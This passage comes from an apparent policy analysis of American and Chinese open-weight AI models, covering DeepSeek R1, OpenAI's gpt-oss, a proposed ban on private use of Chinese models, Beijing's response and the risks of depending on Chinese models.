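Competition from DeepSeek has probably done more for American open models than any ban. Days after R1 appeared, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had been on the wrong side of history over open models. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. A ban on private use would weaken that competition. It would also divide American AI firms, because Anysphere competes with OpenAI and Anthropic in coding tools, and losing Chinese base models would raise only Anysphere's costs.

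### China's reply

Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, said that China opposes "the overstretching of the concept of national security" and would protect its companies, according to *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026). DeepSeek did not immediately comment. A week earlier, the Associated Press had reported that Beijing was proposing to restrict exports of certain advanced AI models, so both governments were trying to limit the same trade.

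The Chinese proposal could affect American dependence on Chinese models, which the House committees consider the main long-term risk. They say that Chinese developers are selling at a loss with state support, and that some newer licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Open weights reduce this risk. When China cut off Skydio's battery supplier, the company had to ration batteries within weeks, but an American company that holds a copy of R1 can run it for as long as it likes. If it were cut off, it would lose access to the next version, and its product would slowly fall behind competitors with newer models. It would have months or years to move to another model, provided that somebody outside China makes a good one it can afford.
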